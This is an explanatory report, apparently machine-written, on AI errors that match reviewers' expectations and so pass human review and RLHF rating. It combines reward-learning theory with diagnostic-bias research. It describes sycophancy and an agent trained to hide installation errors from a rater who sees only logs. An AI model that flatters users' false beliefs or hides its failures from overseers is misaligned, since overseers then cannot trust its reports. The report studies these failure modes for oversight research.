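# Errors that match overseers' priors and why human supervision misses them

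## Errors that fit expectations, and how people review AI outputs

A prior-matching error is a wrong output from an AI system that agrees with what the person checking it already believed. People check AI outputs during training, when paid workers judge a model's answers, and after release, when users such as doctors, lawyers and programmers read its work before relying on it. Both checks depend on the reviewer having a fair chance of noticing a mistake, which is doubtful when the mistake looks just like the answer they expected.

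This could happen as in the following invented case. A 74-year-old woman with long-standing heart failure arrives at a hospital short of breath. An AI tool summarises her record and attributes the breathlessness to worsening heart failure. The doctor already suspected this, and the woman's swollen ankles fit the diagnosis, so the doctor approves the summary and raises her diuretic dose. Further down the record, a nurse had noted that the woman had a knee operation three weeks ago and that only one of her calves is sore. She has a clot in her lung, but nobody looks for it until she collapses two days later.

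Now reverse the mistake. The patient really does have worsening heart failure, and the summary blames a lung clot. The doctor finds this odd, opens the record to see where the idea came from, and strikes it out. The tool was equally wrong both times. (Researchers have studied the same pair of conditions in real hospital records, which come up later, where the report compares error rates.)

The reviewer's *prior* is whatever they believe about the answer before they examine the output. The missed clot is a prior-matching error, and the imaginary clot is a *prior-contradicting error*, a wrong output that conflicts with the reviewer's prior. The *false approval rate* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept as correct, and the worry is that this rate is higher for prior-matching errors. Whether an error matches a prior depends on the reviewer, so the same wrong sentence can match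 one doctor's prior and contradict another's. Having a prior is reasonable. Breathlessness in someone with heart failure often does come from the heart, and a doctor who ignored that would do worse overall.

Clinicians already do this kind of reviewing. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician's role changing from making decisions to reviewing AI output, and warns that output which reinforces an existing suspicion may get less scrutiny. *Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations* (McDonald, 2024) reports a similar warning from Katherine Goodman and colleagues at the University of Maryland that AI summaries could emphasize whatever facts fit the clinician's suspicions. These are warnings, not measurements, but there is some evidence on what summaries get wrong. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence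 chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on a summary tool built into hospital record software. They mostly liked it, and where they found inaccuracies, missing or confusing information was more common than invented information. An omission, such as the missed clot, leaves nothing on the page to conflict with what the reader expects.

### How people supervise AI systems

The standard way to turn human judgment into model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides it into collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model against that reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the version OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. The process has five steps if we include the preparation before RLHF and the user's check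 after it, and a widely shared belief can affect each step.

1. Developers fine-tune a base model, which only continues text, on carefully written questions and answers so that it responds like an assistant. The writers put down what they take to be true. A common misconception can get in here, before anyone has rated anything.

2. Raters (reviewers whose judgments become training data) compare answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. The winner only has to beat the alternatives on the screen. As Lambert points out, every answer in a comparison can be incorrect. A rater who cannot look the matter up has little to go on except which answer sounds right. The instructions that raters follow can carry a belief too, since somebody wrote them.

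3. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer and to give any answer a score. Its target is the raters' preference. If raters reliably prefer a familiar falsehood, then an accurate reward model will score that falsehood highly.

4. The language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model can drift from where it started. How strongly training pushes toward high scores is the *optimisation pressure*. This step need not introduce any new belief, but it can amplify one already present in the scores, by a mechanism that the next section works through mathematically.

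5. In use, a person reads the output and accepts, edits or rejects it, with a prior of their own. Some products also collect a thumbs up or down from users, and developers may use those votes in later training.

If the rater in step 2 and the reviewer in step 5 learned from the same textbooks, the last check is weaker than it looks. Training would tend to remove the errors they both notice, so the errors left for the reviewer would tend to be ones that neither notices.

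Much of the feedback in this process now comes from AI models rather than people. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for a model's judgment. But the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic stated in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. If that is right in general, it is some reason to worry less about human raters, but not on questions where most of them hold the same false belief.

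A growing part of training also uses rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether code passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. A rater's beliefs don't directly affect these rewards, although a badly written test can still reward the wrong thing. So the concern applies mostly to work that has no such check, including most medical summaries.

### Sycophancy, automation bias and noise

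*Sycophancy* is agreement with a belief that the user has stated or implied, even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures how far a model's responses endorse a false belief conveyed in the prompt. This definition deliberately excludes mistakes that a model makes when the prompt conveys no such belief, but prior-matching errors can occur there too. If a doctor writes "this is her heart failure again, isn't it?" and the model wrongly agrees, that is sycophancy. If the doctor writes only "summarise this record" and the model gives the same wrong answer, it is not sycophancy, because the prompt contained no belief to agree with.

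The boundary is less clear in practice, because Shapira and colleagues also count beliefs that a user implies through tone, framing or earlier turns of a conversation. A request headed "heart failure follow-up" might be a cue. The natural test is to remove the cue and see whether the error remains. The distinction also matters for remedies. Lambert mentions the open question of whether, in data collection, the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. Separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy, since the rater would have no stated view to flatter, but it would not help with a false belief that both people hold.

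*Automation bias* is following a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes its clearest form, in which clinicians might reverse a correct decision because the tool disagrees. The doctor in the invented case didn't reverse a decision, because the summary agreed with a view the doctor already held. This is *false confirmation*, which happens when an AI system reinforces a person's wrong judgment by making the same mistake.

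Someone who defers to the machine regardless will approve errors that contradict their prior as well as errors that match it, so pure automation bias raises both false approval rates. So does complacency, AHRQ's term for poor monitoring of a system that is usually reliable. A gap between the two rates would point to the reviewer's prior. A high false approval rate alone does not distinguish between these explanations, and in a busy clinic all of them may operate together.

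Random rating errors tend to cancel out. Suppose raters compare two answers of equal merit. Some misread and some click the wrong button, but these slips fall on both sides, so with enough ratings the result stays close to 50%. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate the effect of a bias that many raters share. If a fifth of the ratings come from people who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the first answer, that answer's share rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or three points, to 53%. Collecting more ratings does not remove this shift. Checking whether raters agree with each other does not remove it either, because people who share a misconception will agree.

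Their paper is about stress and working conditions, and it offers a hypothesis without data from real rating teams. The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the shift. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) provides a little experimental support. It tested how corrupted ratings affect models that learn to predict preferences. With random errors in 30% of the ratings, the predictions still accounted for more than half of the variation in scores. Systematic distortions did more damage, and at 50% contamination the figure fell below 40%. Because the contamination levels differ, the gap between those figures doesn't fairly measure how much worse systematic distortions are. The systematic distortion was also crude, with raters consistently scoring too high or too low. That bias cancels when two answers are compared, because it raises or lowers both scores,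 whereas a false belief about the subject favours one answer over the other and does not cancel.

### Diagnostic error and its named biases

Doctors make mistakes that fit their expectations even when no AI is involved, and medicine has terms for these mistakes. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares several definitions of diagnostic error. In an influential one from Mark Graber and colleagues, a diagnosis is *missed* if nobody ever makes it, *wrong* if doctors make another diagnosis before the correct one, and *delayed* if doctors had enough information to make it earlier. Identifying any of these errors depends on more definitive information that arrives later, such as a scan, an operation or an autopsy.

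A rival definition, from Hardeep Singh and colleagues, counts only missed opportunities to make the correct diagnosis from the evidence available at the time. In AI review, approving a false output that no reviewer could have known was false is an error by Graber's definition but not by Singh's. In the invented case, the nurse's note was in the record, so the doctor's approval is an error by both definitions.

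Three biases come up again and again in this literature:

- *Anchoring* is giving too much weight to an early piece of information and adjusting too little afterwards. The words "known heart failure" at the top of a referral could act as an anchor.
- *Confirmation bias* is seeking, noticing or trusting evidence for a belief more than evidence against it. The doctor who notes the swollen ankles and never compares the two calves is doing this.
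- *Premature closure* is stopping once a diagnosis seems to fit, before verifying it. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, quote the clinical motto: "when the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops".

People often confuse anchoring with confirmation bias. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that anchoring happens when a person first weighs the information, and that even an irrelevant number can cause it. Confirmation bias requires a hypothesis, which then guides what the person looks for and how they interpret it. A well-known teaching example in Merck Manuals' *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* describes clinicians who blame a man's illness on his pancreas although his pancreatic enzymes are normal. They suppose that the laboratory made a mistake or that the man is lying about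 his drinking, and so are late to find a stomach ulcer. The manual calls this anchoring, but explaining away contrary evidence is close to what Martínez and Martínez mean by confirmation bias.

This dispute is partly about labels, but it matters in practice because the two biases may need different remedies. It also affects study design. Martínez and Martínez criticise an experiment in which patients suggested a diagnosis to their doctors, because the researchers never recorded what the doctors suspected beforehand and so could not tell whether the suggestion gave them a new idea or strengthened one they already had. An experiment on AI review has the same problem if nobody asks for the reviewer's opinion before showing the output, because a wrong answer that seems to fit the reviewer's prior may have created that belief.

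The shortcuts behind these biases often work well. Amoretti and Lalumera give the example of a doctor deciding who needs the coronary care unit. If the heart tracing shows a particular abnormality, the doctor sends the patient there at once, and otherwise goes on to further questions. This search for confirmation is fast and reliable. A reviewer who reads surprising outputs more closely than expected ones may likewise be using limited time sensibly, but is more likely to miss errors when the expected answer is wrong.

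### What medicine can and cannot tell us

Medicine is a useful comparison mainly because the right answer often emerges later, when a clot shows on a scan or the patient comes back. Hospitals also see enormous numbers of cases, and researchers can search the records for signs of earlier mistakes. Khan and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to find patients with a frequently missed disease, such as stroke, who had recently come in with a warning symptom, such as headache. A reviewer of AI-written history or legal analysis may never find out whether it was right. Diagnostic researchers have also dealt for decades with a problem that AI oversight shares. Doctors are not always aware of their own errors, so asking them to report their mistakes gives an undercount.

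Researchers have mostly used experiments and simulations to study how doctors reason, but real diagnostic errors nearly always have several causes, including poor communication and badly organised care. Amoretti and Lalumera cite an estimate from older studies that cognitive factors alone account for up to 28% of diagnostic errors, and expectation can explain only part of that share.

The larger difference is that a model trained on ratings changes in response to what raters reward, whereas diseases do not adapt to doctors. If raters reliably approve a certain kind of mistake, training can make it more frequent, but when doctors keep missing lung clots, the clots do not start to look more like heart failure. Medicine is therefore a good guide to how people miss errors, and perhaps to what helps them notice, but a poor guide to how training changes a model's errors.

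One question is whether reviewers miss errors that match their priors more often than errors of similar difficulty and seriousness that contradict them. Answering it requires cases where the researchers know both the truth and the reviewer's prior. Another question is whether training on ratings from people who share a false belief makes errors that fit that belief more common. Answering this requires experiments on models, with a comparison group whose raters do not share the belief.

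Three methods might catch these errors after they occur. An *adversarial reviewer* is a person or model whose task is to find what is wrong with an output. A checklist or *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria for scoring an output, makes reviewers look at things they would otherwise skip. A *base-rate audit* compares how often a conclusion is reached across many outputs with its *base rate*, meaning how often it is true in the relevant population. If an AI tool attributes 95% of breathlessness in heart failure patients to the heart, and later tests put the true figure at 85%, something is wrong, even if every summary looked reasonable to the doctor who approved it.

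## The theory of why such errors pass review and earn reward

A reviewer who cannot check everything would sensibly check the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose a doctor reviews AI summaries for 1,000 breathless patients, each of whom has either heart failure or a lung clot. The doctor correctly believes that 85% have heart failure, and the tool names the right cause 90% of the time in both groups. The tool will name heart failure in 780 summaries, of which 15 are wrong (about 2%), and a clot in the other 220, of which 85 are wrong (about 39%). If the doctor has time to check only 220 summaries, they should check the ones that name a clot.

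If the checks are reliable, this catches 85 of the 100 errors, whereas checking 220 summaries at random would catch about 22. But the 15 errors that get through all match the doctor's prior. The false approval rate is 100% for these errors and zero for errors that contradict the prior, even though the prior is accurate and the doctor has used the time as well as possible. Anchoring and confirmation bias may widen this gap in practice, but it can appear without them.

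Some evidence suggests that checking follows perceived risk. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked AI-written drafts against company statements, looking up one line at a time. The model made about seven fewer lookups per draft when the prompt put the error rate at 3% instead of the true 30%. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) assumes that people, unless the task forces them to check, are more likely to do so when the assistant seems less reliable. Both works are about trust in the assistant as a whole, but the doctor's case also involves judging a single output. By Bayes' rule, an unexpected answer from an assistant of known reliability is more likely to be wrong than an expected one.

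### Attention and defaults

The doctor in this example either checks a summary fully or not at all. Real reviewers read some things closely and skim others, and Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a model that allows for this. A rater compares two answers, and the log-odds of preferring the first are

*log-odds = a × Δ + d*

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of its not happening, so 0 corresponds to 50%, +1 to 73% and −1 to 27%. Δ is the difference in quality that the rater would see after full consideration. The multiplier *a* is attention, which can be zero but not negative. The default *d* covers everything that pulls the rater toward one answer regardless of its quality, such as its position on the screen, its format or the rater's prior. (Xing writes attention as β, a letter needed below for optimisation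 pressure.)

Muscle does not turn into fat when people stop exercising, but many people think it does. Suppose a rater compares two answers to this question, the first a fluent yes and the second a correct no. Let Δ be −2, because the first answer is clearly worse on reflection, and *d* be +1, because it sounds right. With full attention (*a* = 1), the log-odds of picking the false answer are −1, so the rater picks it 27% of the time. At *a* = 0.5 the two terms cancel, and each answer is equally likely to be picked. The rater picks the false answer about 65% of the time at *a* = 0.2, and 73% at *a* = 0, where quality has no influence. The crossover comes where *a* equals the default *d* divided by the size of the quality difference Δ, and below that level of attention the rater picks the false answer more often than the correct one.

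Xing motivates this formula with rational inattention, an economic theory in which a person must spend effort to get information before choosing. Under the theory's assumptions, the weight a person gives to the difference in quality between the options is the inverse of the effort that information takes. The person's general tendency to choose one option is added as a separate term, and priors act through that term. Closer reading gives quality more weight against the term but does not shrink it. The derivation holds under particular conditions, and Xing applies the formula more widely as a simplification.

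The model lets attention vary between comparisons but doesn't tie it to surprise. If raters behave like the doctor, they start with a favourable default for an answer that fits their prior, and they also pay it less attention, which is the only thing that could overcome that default. They would start with an unfavourable default for a surprising answer, but they would read it more closely.

A developer who sees only the ratings can't easily detect this. At *a* = 0.5, the raters split evenly between the truth and the misconception. The usual model for learning rewards, Bradley–Terry, assumes that the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two answers' reward scores, so it treats an even split as a sign that the answers are equally good. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, but the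 ratings look the same in both cases. Xing also proves that for *any* assignment of quality to the answers, some set of defaults would reproduce the same choices exactly, so fitting a larger reward model to the same ratings cannot distinguish the two cases.

Uneven attention can mislead a reward model even without defaults. In Xing's example, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters favour the better answer in every pair, but their preference is weak in the two pairs that include A and five times as strong between B and C. The fitted scores then rank B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

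Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two language models. If a single score for each model explained the votes, model A's advantage over model B plus B's advantage over model C would equal A's advantage over C. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, departures from this made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant, but it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Pooling voters with different tastes could also produce it, so it is weak evidence for the attention model in particular.

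The model's parts are easier to see in another dataset Xing analysed, in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same real difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with about the same increase in the log-odds of choosing it as a full step in actual quality, though people may also look longer at a bar they have already chosen. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Decision times might therefore help developers distinguish comparisons that are close from those where a real difference is hidden, though judging angles is very different from judging medical summaries. Xing suggests that annotation platforms release decision times.

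### How selection works on approved errors

Shapira and colleagues analyse an ideal version of RLHF's optimisation step, in which training strikes the exact best balance between earning reward and staying near the base model. The trained model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x* is then

*π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y))*

where π_base is the model before this training, *r* is the reward and β is the optimisation pressure. The sign ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to one. In this idealisation training creates no new answers. It takes each answer that the base model might have given and multiplies its probability by a weight, exp(βr), that grows exponentially with the reward.

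Now pick any feature that an answer can have, and let *g* be 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest. The covariance theorem gives the effect of training on how common the feature is:

*change in frequency of g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z*

The covariance is taken over the base model's answers to the prompt, and Z is the average of their weights, exp(βr). After training, the average of *g* equals the base model's average of *g* × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the base model's average of *g* leaves the covariance divided by Z. So the feature becomes more common exactly when the answers that have it have a higher average weight than the answers that don't.

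Under weak pressure, β is small and exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so comparing average weights amounts to comparing average rewards. This gives the *mean-gap condition*, in which a feature spreads if answers with it earn a higher average reward than answers without it. Under strong pressure, the few highest-scoring answers dominate the average weight, so a feature can spread even if answers with it earn a lower average reward.

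Shapira and colleagues use the theorem to explain sycophancy, but it applies to any behaviour that *g* can describe, including prior-matching errors that are not sycophantic.

The same relation appears in the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how traits spread. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses the equation's selection term to predict that, early in training, a feature's frequency changes roughly in proportion to its covariance with reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulation in which reward depends on the quality of an action, and a separate trait is correlated with that quality to varying degrees. Under the same reward rule, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. Familiar falsehoods can therefore spread under human ratings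 even if raters do not reward them as such, provided they tend to come with something raters do reward, such as sounding plausible.

A reward gap between answers with the error and answers without it can come only from comparisons that pair one of each. Shapira and colleagues define the *mixed-pair bias statistic* as the average, over all such pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the erroneous answer. If the Bradley–Terry model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, this statistic equals the mean reward gap. If the fit is imperfect, a positive statistic still guarantees a positive gap as long as it is large enough compared with the fitting error. In Xing's terms, the log-odds in each pair are *a* × Δ + *d*, so the error earns more reward when, averaged over the pairs, the default outweighs any quality difference the raters notice.

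Training can make an error rarer even if raters usually prefer it. Suppose the error wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where it appears in a laughable form. It wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, because a 99-to-1 loss counts for far more than a 60-to-40 win. Because this average is negative, weak optimisation would make the error rarer.

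Developers can also select for high reward without further training, through *best-of-N* sampling. The model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Let U be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N multiplies the answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), so the frequency of any feature g changes by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). With N = 16, an answer with median reward reaches the user about 1/2,000 as often as the model writes it, and an answer near the top about 16 times as often. Again, a feature becomes more common if it is overrepresented among high-scoring answers.

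### A worked example

Suppose the base model gives a correct answer 60% of the time, a prior-matching error 20% and a prior-contradicting error 20%. Let the reward for each kind of answer be the rate at which raters approve it, and let β be 5. Raters approve the correct answer 90% of the time if they expect it, but only 40% of the time if it surprises them.

| Kind of answer | Base model | Approval, expected truth | After training | Approval, surprising truth | After training |
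|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 0.9 | 88% | 0.4 | 37% |
| Prior-matching error | 20% | 0.7 | 11% | 0.7 | 55% |
| Prior-contradicting error | 20% | 0.3 | 1.5% | 0.3 | 7.5% |

The first set of results comes from multiplying 60% by exp(4.5), 20% by exp(3.5) and 20% by exp(1.5), then rescaling the three products to add up to 100%.

When raters expect the truth, training reduces total errors from 40% to about 12%, and even prior-matching errors become rarer. But their share of all errors rises from half to 88%. If reviewers of the deployed model approve each kind of error at the same rate as the raters, the overall share of errors they approve rises from 50% to 65%, because most of the errors they were good at catching are gone.

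When the truth is surprising, training raises the share of outputs that are errors from 40% to about 63%, and more than half of all outputs are then prior-matching errors. Raters can discourage truth in this way without preferring falsehood as such. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) describes a comparable problem in a formal model of scholarly review. Papers that agree with an AI's answer pass, while careful papers that disagree pass only some of the time, even when the AI is wrong.

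In both cases, the ratio of prior-matching to prior-contradicting errors grows by the same factor, exp(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4. That factor depends only on β and the gap between the two error types' approval rates, not on the truth's approval rate. Reward always shifts errors here toward the prior-matching kind, but it makes errors more common overall only where the truth is less expected than the mistake. At moderate pressure this boundary is slightly imprecise. With β = 5, prior-matching errors become more common once approval of the truth drops below about 0.75. That threshold is a little above their own approval rate of 0.7 because they pick up some of the share that prior-contradicting errors lose. Total errors rise only when approval of the truth drops below about 0.59. As β grows, both thresholds approach 0.7.

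The numbers are invented, and using approval rates as rewards is a simplification because Bradley–Terry rewards are on a log-odds scale. The β of 5 doesn't correspond to a setting in any real training run.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from making a behaviour more common. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every answer that shows the behaviour. In the example of the surprising truth above, a penalty of about 0.32 would hold prior-matching errors at 20%. To apply the correction to sycophancy, developers need a program that detects agreement with a false belief the user has conveyed, which is hard but feasible. To apply it to prior-matching errors, they would need to detect mistakes that their own raters miss, which is already most of the problem.

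### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour answers that endorse a false belief. They used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an unwarranted challenge, including the question about muscle and fat. For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and to be accurate in the other 64. Three public reward models trained on human preferences then scored the answers. On about 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the false belief scored higher on average.

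As N grew, best-of-N sampling chose sycophantic answers more often on prompts where agreeing with the false belief scored higher, and less often on the other prompts. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

These results are stronger evidence for the selection mechanism than for the 30 to 40% figure. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in warmth or confidence as well as in accuracy, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone. The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. The false belief was always visible in the prompt. The test therefore shows that rewards can favour errors, but not how often they favour errors that match what raters privately believe.

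Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters would favour a false answer. A rater might find agreement kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater might share the belief and prefer the answer that matches it, which they call *self-agreement*. Only self-agreement also applies to prompts that convey no belief, so it is the explanation relevant to prior-matching errors. They conjecture that if self-agreement is important, sycophancy should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but they did not test this.

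Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They graded how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three sets of human ratings, and looked separately at moral and interpersonal claims that their AI grader had judged invalid. For these claims, they compared the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable with the share in which the rejected answer was. The preferred answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and by 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset whose raters imagined that they had written the requests. The difference was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters across five countries to capture diverse values, so its raters slightly favoured pushback.

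That ordering fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions. Across all claims, the gap was larger in HH-RLHF (10.6 points) than in Chatbot Arena (8.6), which fits the conjecture less well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to show *inappropriate* agreement, by at most 2.3 points in any dataset. They conclude that it is too simple to say human ratings teach flattery across the board. This is a fair objection to the view that raters always reward familiar falsehoods. But it does not contradict the covariance theorem, which applies to each prompt separately, because a small average can hide a large gap on the questions people commonly get wrong.

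### Why more raters do not help

When raters judge independently and each is more likely than not to approve an error, taking a majority vote among more of them makes the error more likely to pass. Suppose each rater has a 0.65 chance of wrongly approving a particular error. A majority will approve it about 72% of the time on a panel of three, about 85% on a panel of 11, and more than 99% on a panel of 101.

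This is the Condorcet jury theorem in reverse. The 1785 theorem underlies much of the intuition for combining many judgments, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) points out. As a group of independent voters grows, its majority becomes more reliable if each voter is right more often than not, and less reliable if each is wrong more often than not. If each rater had a 0.35 chance of wrongly approving the error, a majority of 11 would do so only 15% of the time. Adding raters therefore improves the verdict on most questions but makes it worse on those where a misconception is common.

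The raters' slips in this calculation are independent. Correlated slips are a separate problem, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who work under the same conditions. If ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. This makes the average less precise but, unlike a shared misconception, does not bias it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of ten AI judges were also correlated, by 0.21 on average, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

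Training can amplify even a small shift in the average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the shift from 50% to 53% in their earlier example gives the favoured answer a reward advantage of about 0.12. At β = 5, this advantage multiplies the answer's odds by about 1.8, so two answers the base model gave equally often would end up in a ratio of about 65 to 35.

More attention reduces these errors even when adding raters does not. In the muscle example, raising *a* from 0.2 to 1 cuts each rater's chance of choosing the false answer from 65% to 27%, and with the same 11 raters, the majority is then wrong about 5% of the time instead of 85%. Xing shows that the information in each rating falls with the square of attention, so at a fifth of the attention, learning which answer is better takes roughly 25 times as many ratings. That figure assumes raters have no default that favors the worse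 answer. By the same reasoning, a second reviewer who reads more closely or starts from a different belief could help more than many additional votes from the same pool.

### Raters who see only part of the situation

Even attentive raters can miss an error when they can't see the relevant fact. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an AI system has done. In its model, the rater has sound values and does not favor flattery. The rater infers what probably happened from the visible evidence and judges the result by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so with unlimited data it learns how good each course of action *looks* to the rater and trains the system to look good.

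Their main theorem compares the truly best policy, or way for the system to behave, with a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't. If what the rater sees depends only on what happened, the policy that looks best must show at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the rater overestimates its results more than those of the truly best policy, and its apparent performance is higher. In *overjustification*, the rater underestimates its results less than those of the truly best policy, but its true performance is worse. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the rater's average overestimation minus the average underestimation. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best, because its apparent value is higher and its true value is lower, so the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

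In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can hide any error messages from the installation. When the log doesn't mention a package, the rater doesn't know whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In simulations, the agent switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at exactly the level of rater suspicion that the theory predicted. In a companion example, a rater who is too suspicious of missing entries trains the agent to fill the log with details that nobody wants.

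The rater's prior can determine which behaviour earns reward, even when the rater reads every visible line. For example, a rater may see a medical summary but not the record behind it. If the summary doesn't mention a recent operation, the rater has to guess whether there was none or the model left it out. If heart failure already seems a good explanation for the patient's symptoms, the rater has no reason to suspect an omission, and the model loses no reward for leaving out the operation. This example applies the theory by analogy, since Lang and colleagues did not study medical summaries or factual misconceptions.

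Lang and colleagues also ask whether an algorithm could correct for the rater's beliefs if it knew them. In small simulations, this produced the best behaviour in three of four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. Some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited ratings and a perfect model of the rater. If a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, ratings based on logs cannot show how much worse the rater would consider the suppression. However, a rater who knew exactly how the system tends to behave, and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, would not be misled on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that raters would do better if they knew how often a model leaves things out.

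### When selection fails

Training can amplify a feature only if some of the base model's answers have it and others don't. For a yes-or-no feature, the covariance theorem contains the factor *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the base model's answers that have the feature. If the base model is already confident of the truth, this factor is close to zero and training changes little. Shapira and colleagues write that this "effectively eliminates the amplification effect", which is right for moderate pressure, but only in absolute terms. Suppose all answers are either correct and approved at 0.4 or prior-matching errors approved at 0.7, with β = 5 as before. Errors that start at 20% of answers end at about 53%. Errors that start at 1% end at about 4%, which is a small absolute change but makes them about four times as common.

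Basing reward on whether a computer verifies the answer also stops errors from earning more reward when they match overseers' priors. In the worked example, suppose correct answers earn 1 and both kinds of error earn 0. At β = 5, errors drop to less than 0.5% of outputs and remain evenly split between prior-matching and prior-contradicting.

Finally, raters may reward surprising answers that are well supported. An unexpected answer that quotes the relevant line of the record could score higher than a bland expected one, and under strong pressure a few such answers can be enough to make errors rarer. Suppose every prior-matching error scores 1, while nine in ten correct answers score 0 and the tenth, which has excellent evidence, scores 3. The errors have the higher average reward, and at β = 0.5 training makes them more common. At β = 1, the high scores of the well-evidenced answers count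 for more, and training makes the errors rarer. This depends on the base model sometimes producing such answers and on raters recognising them, which only experiments with human evaluators can establish. Training can also make errors more common in the same way, if a few unusually persuasive mistakes score higher than many plainly worded correct answers.

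## Experiments on doctors given misleading first impressions

The theory assumes that an expectation can pull a person toward a wrong answer. Researchers test this on doctors by creating the expectation themselves. They write *vignettes*, short cases whose correct diagnosis they know, and lead some doctors to have a particular wrong diagnosis in mind. If those doctors do worse than similar doctors who read the same cases without it, the expectation is the likely cause. Watching doctors at work cannot isolate this effect, because an unusual illness often gives a misleading first impression and is also harder to diagnose. None of the doctors in these experiments had help from AI.

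### A disease seen recently

Showing doctors a patient with a particular disease can bring that diagnosis to mind when they see another patient. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, used this method to study *availability bias*, which is overestimating how likely a diagnosis is because it comes to mind easily. Thirty-six residents (doctors training in a specialty) in Rotterdam first judged the diagnoses of six cases. They then gave their first-impression diagnoses for eight new cases, four of which resembled an earlier case but had a different cause.

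The 18 second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alike cases and 2.19 on the rest. They also gave the misleading diagnosis twice as often if they had met it in the first round, 1.44 times per resident against 0.72. But the 18 first-year residents did better on the look-alikes, scoring 2.03 against 1.42. Averaged over both years, the scores on the two kinds of case are almost identical, at about 1.8, so the experiment doesn't show that a recent case misleads doctors in general. Health Imaging's report on the study quotes the researchers' explanation that the bias depends on expertise and on how the doctor reasons, since doctors tend to rely more on quick recognition as they gain experience. That might explain why the earlier case didn't harm the first-years' scores, but not why it seemed to improve them.

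In the last round, the residents reanalysed the findings in the look-alike cases step by step. Scores rose to 2.03 for the second-years and 2.31 for the first-years. Every resident did this, so a second look of any kind might have produced some of the gain.

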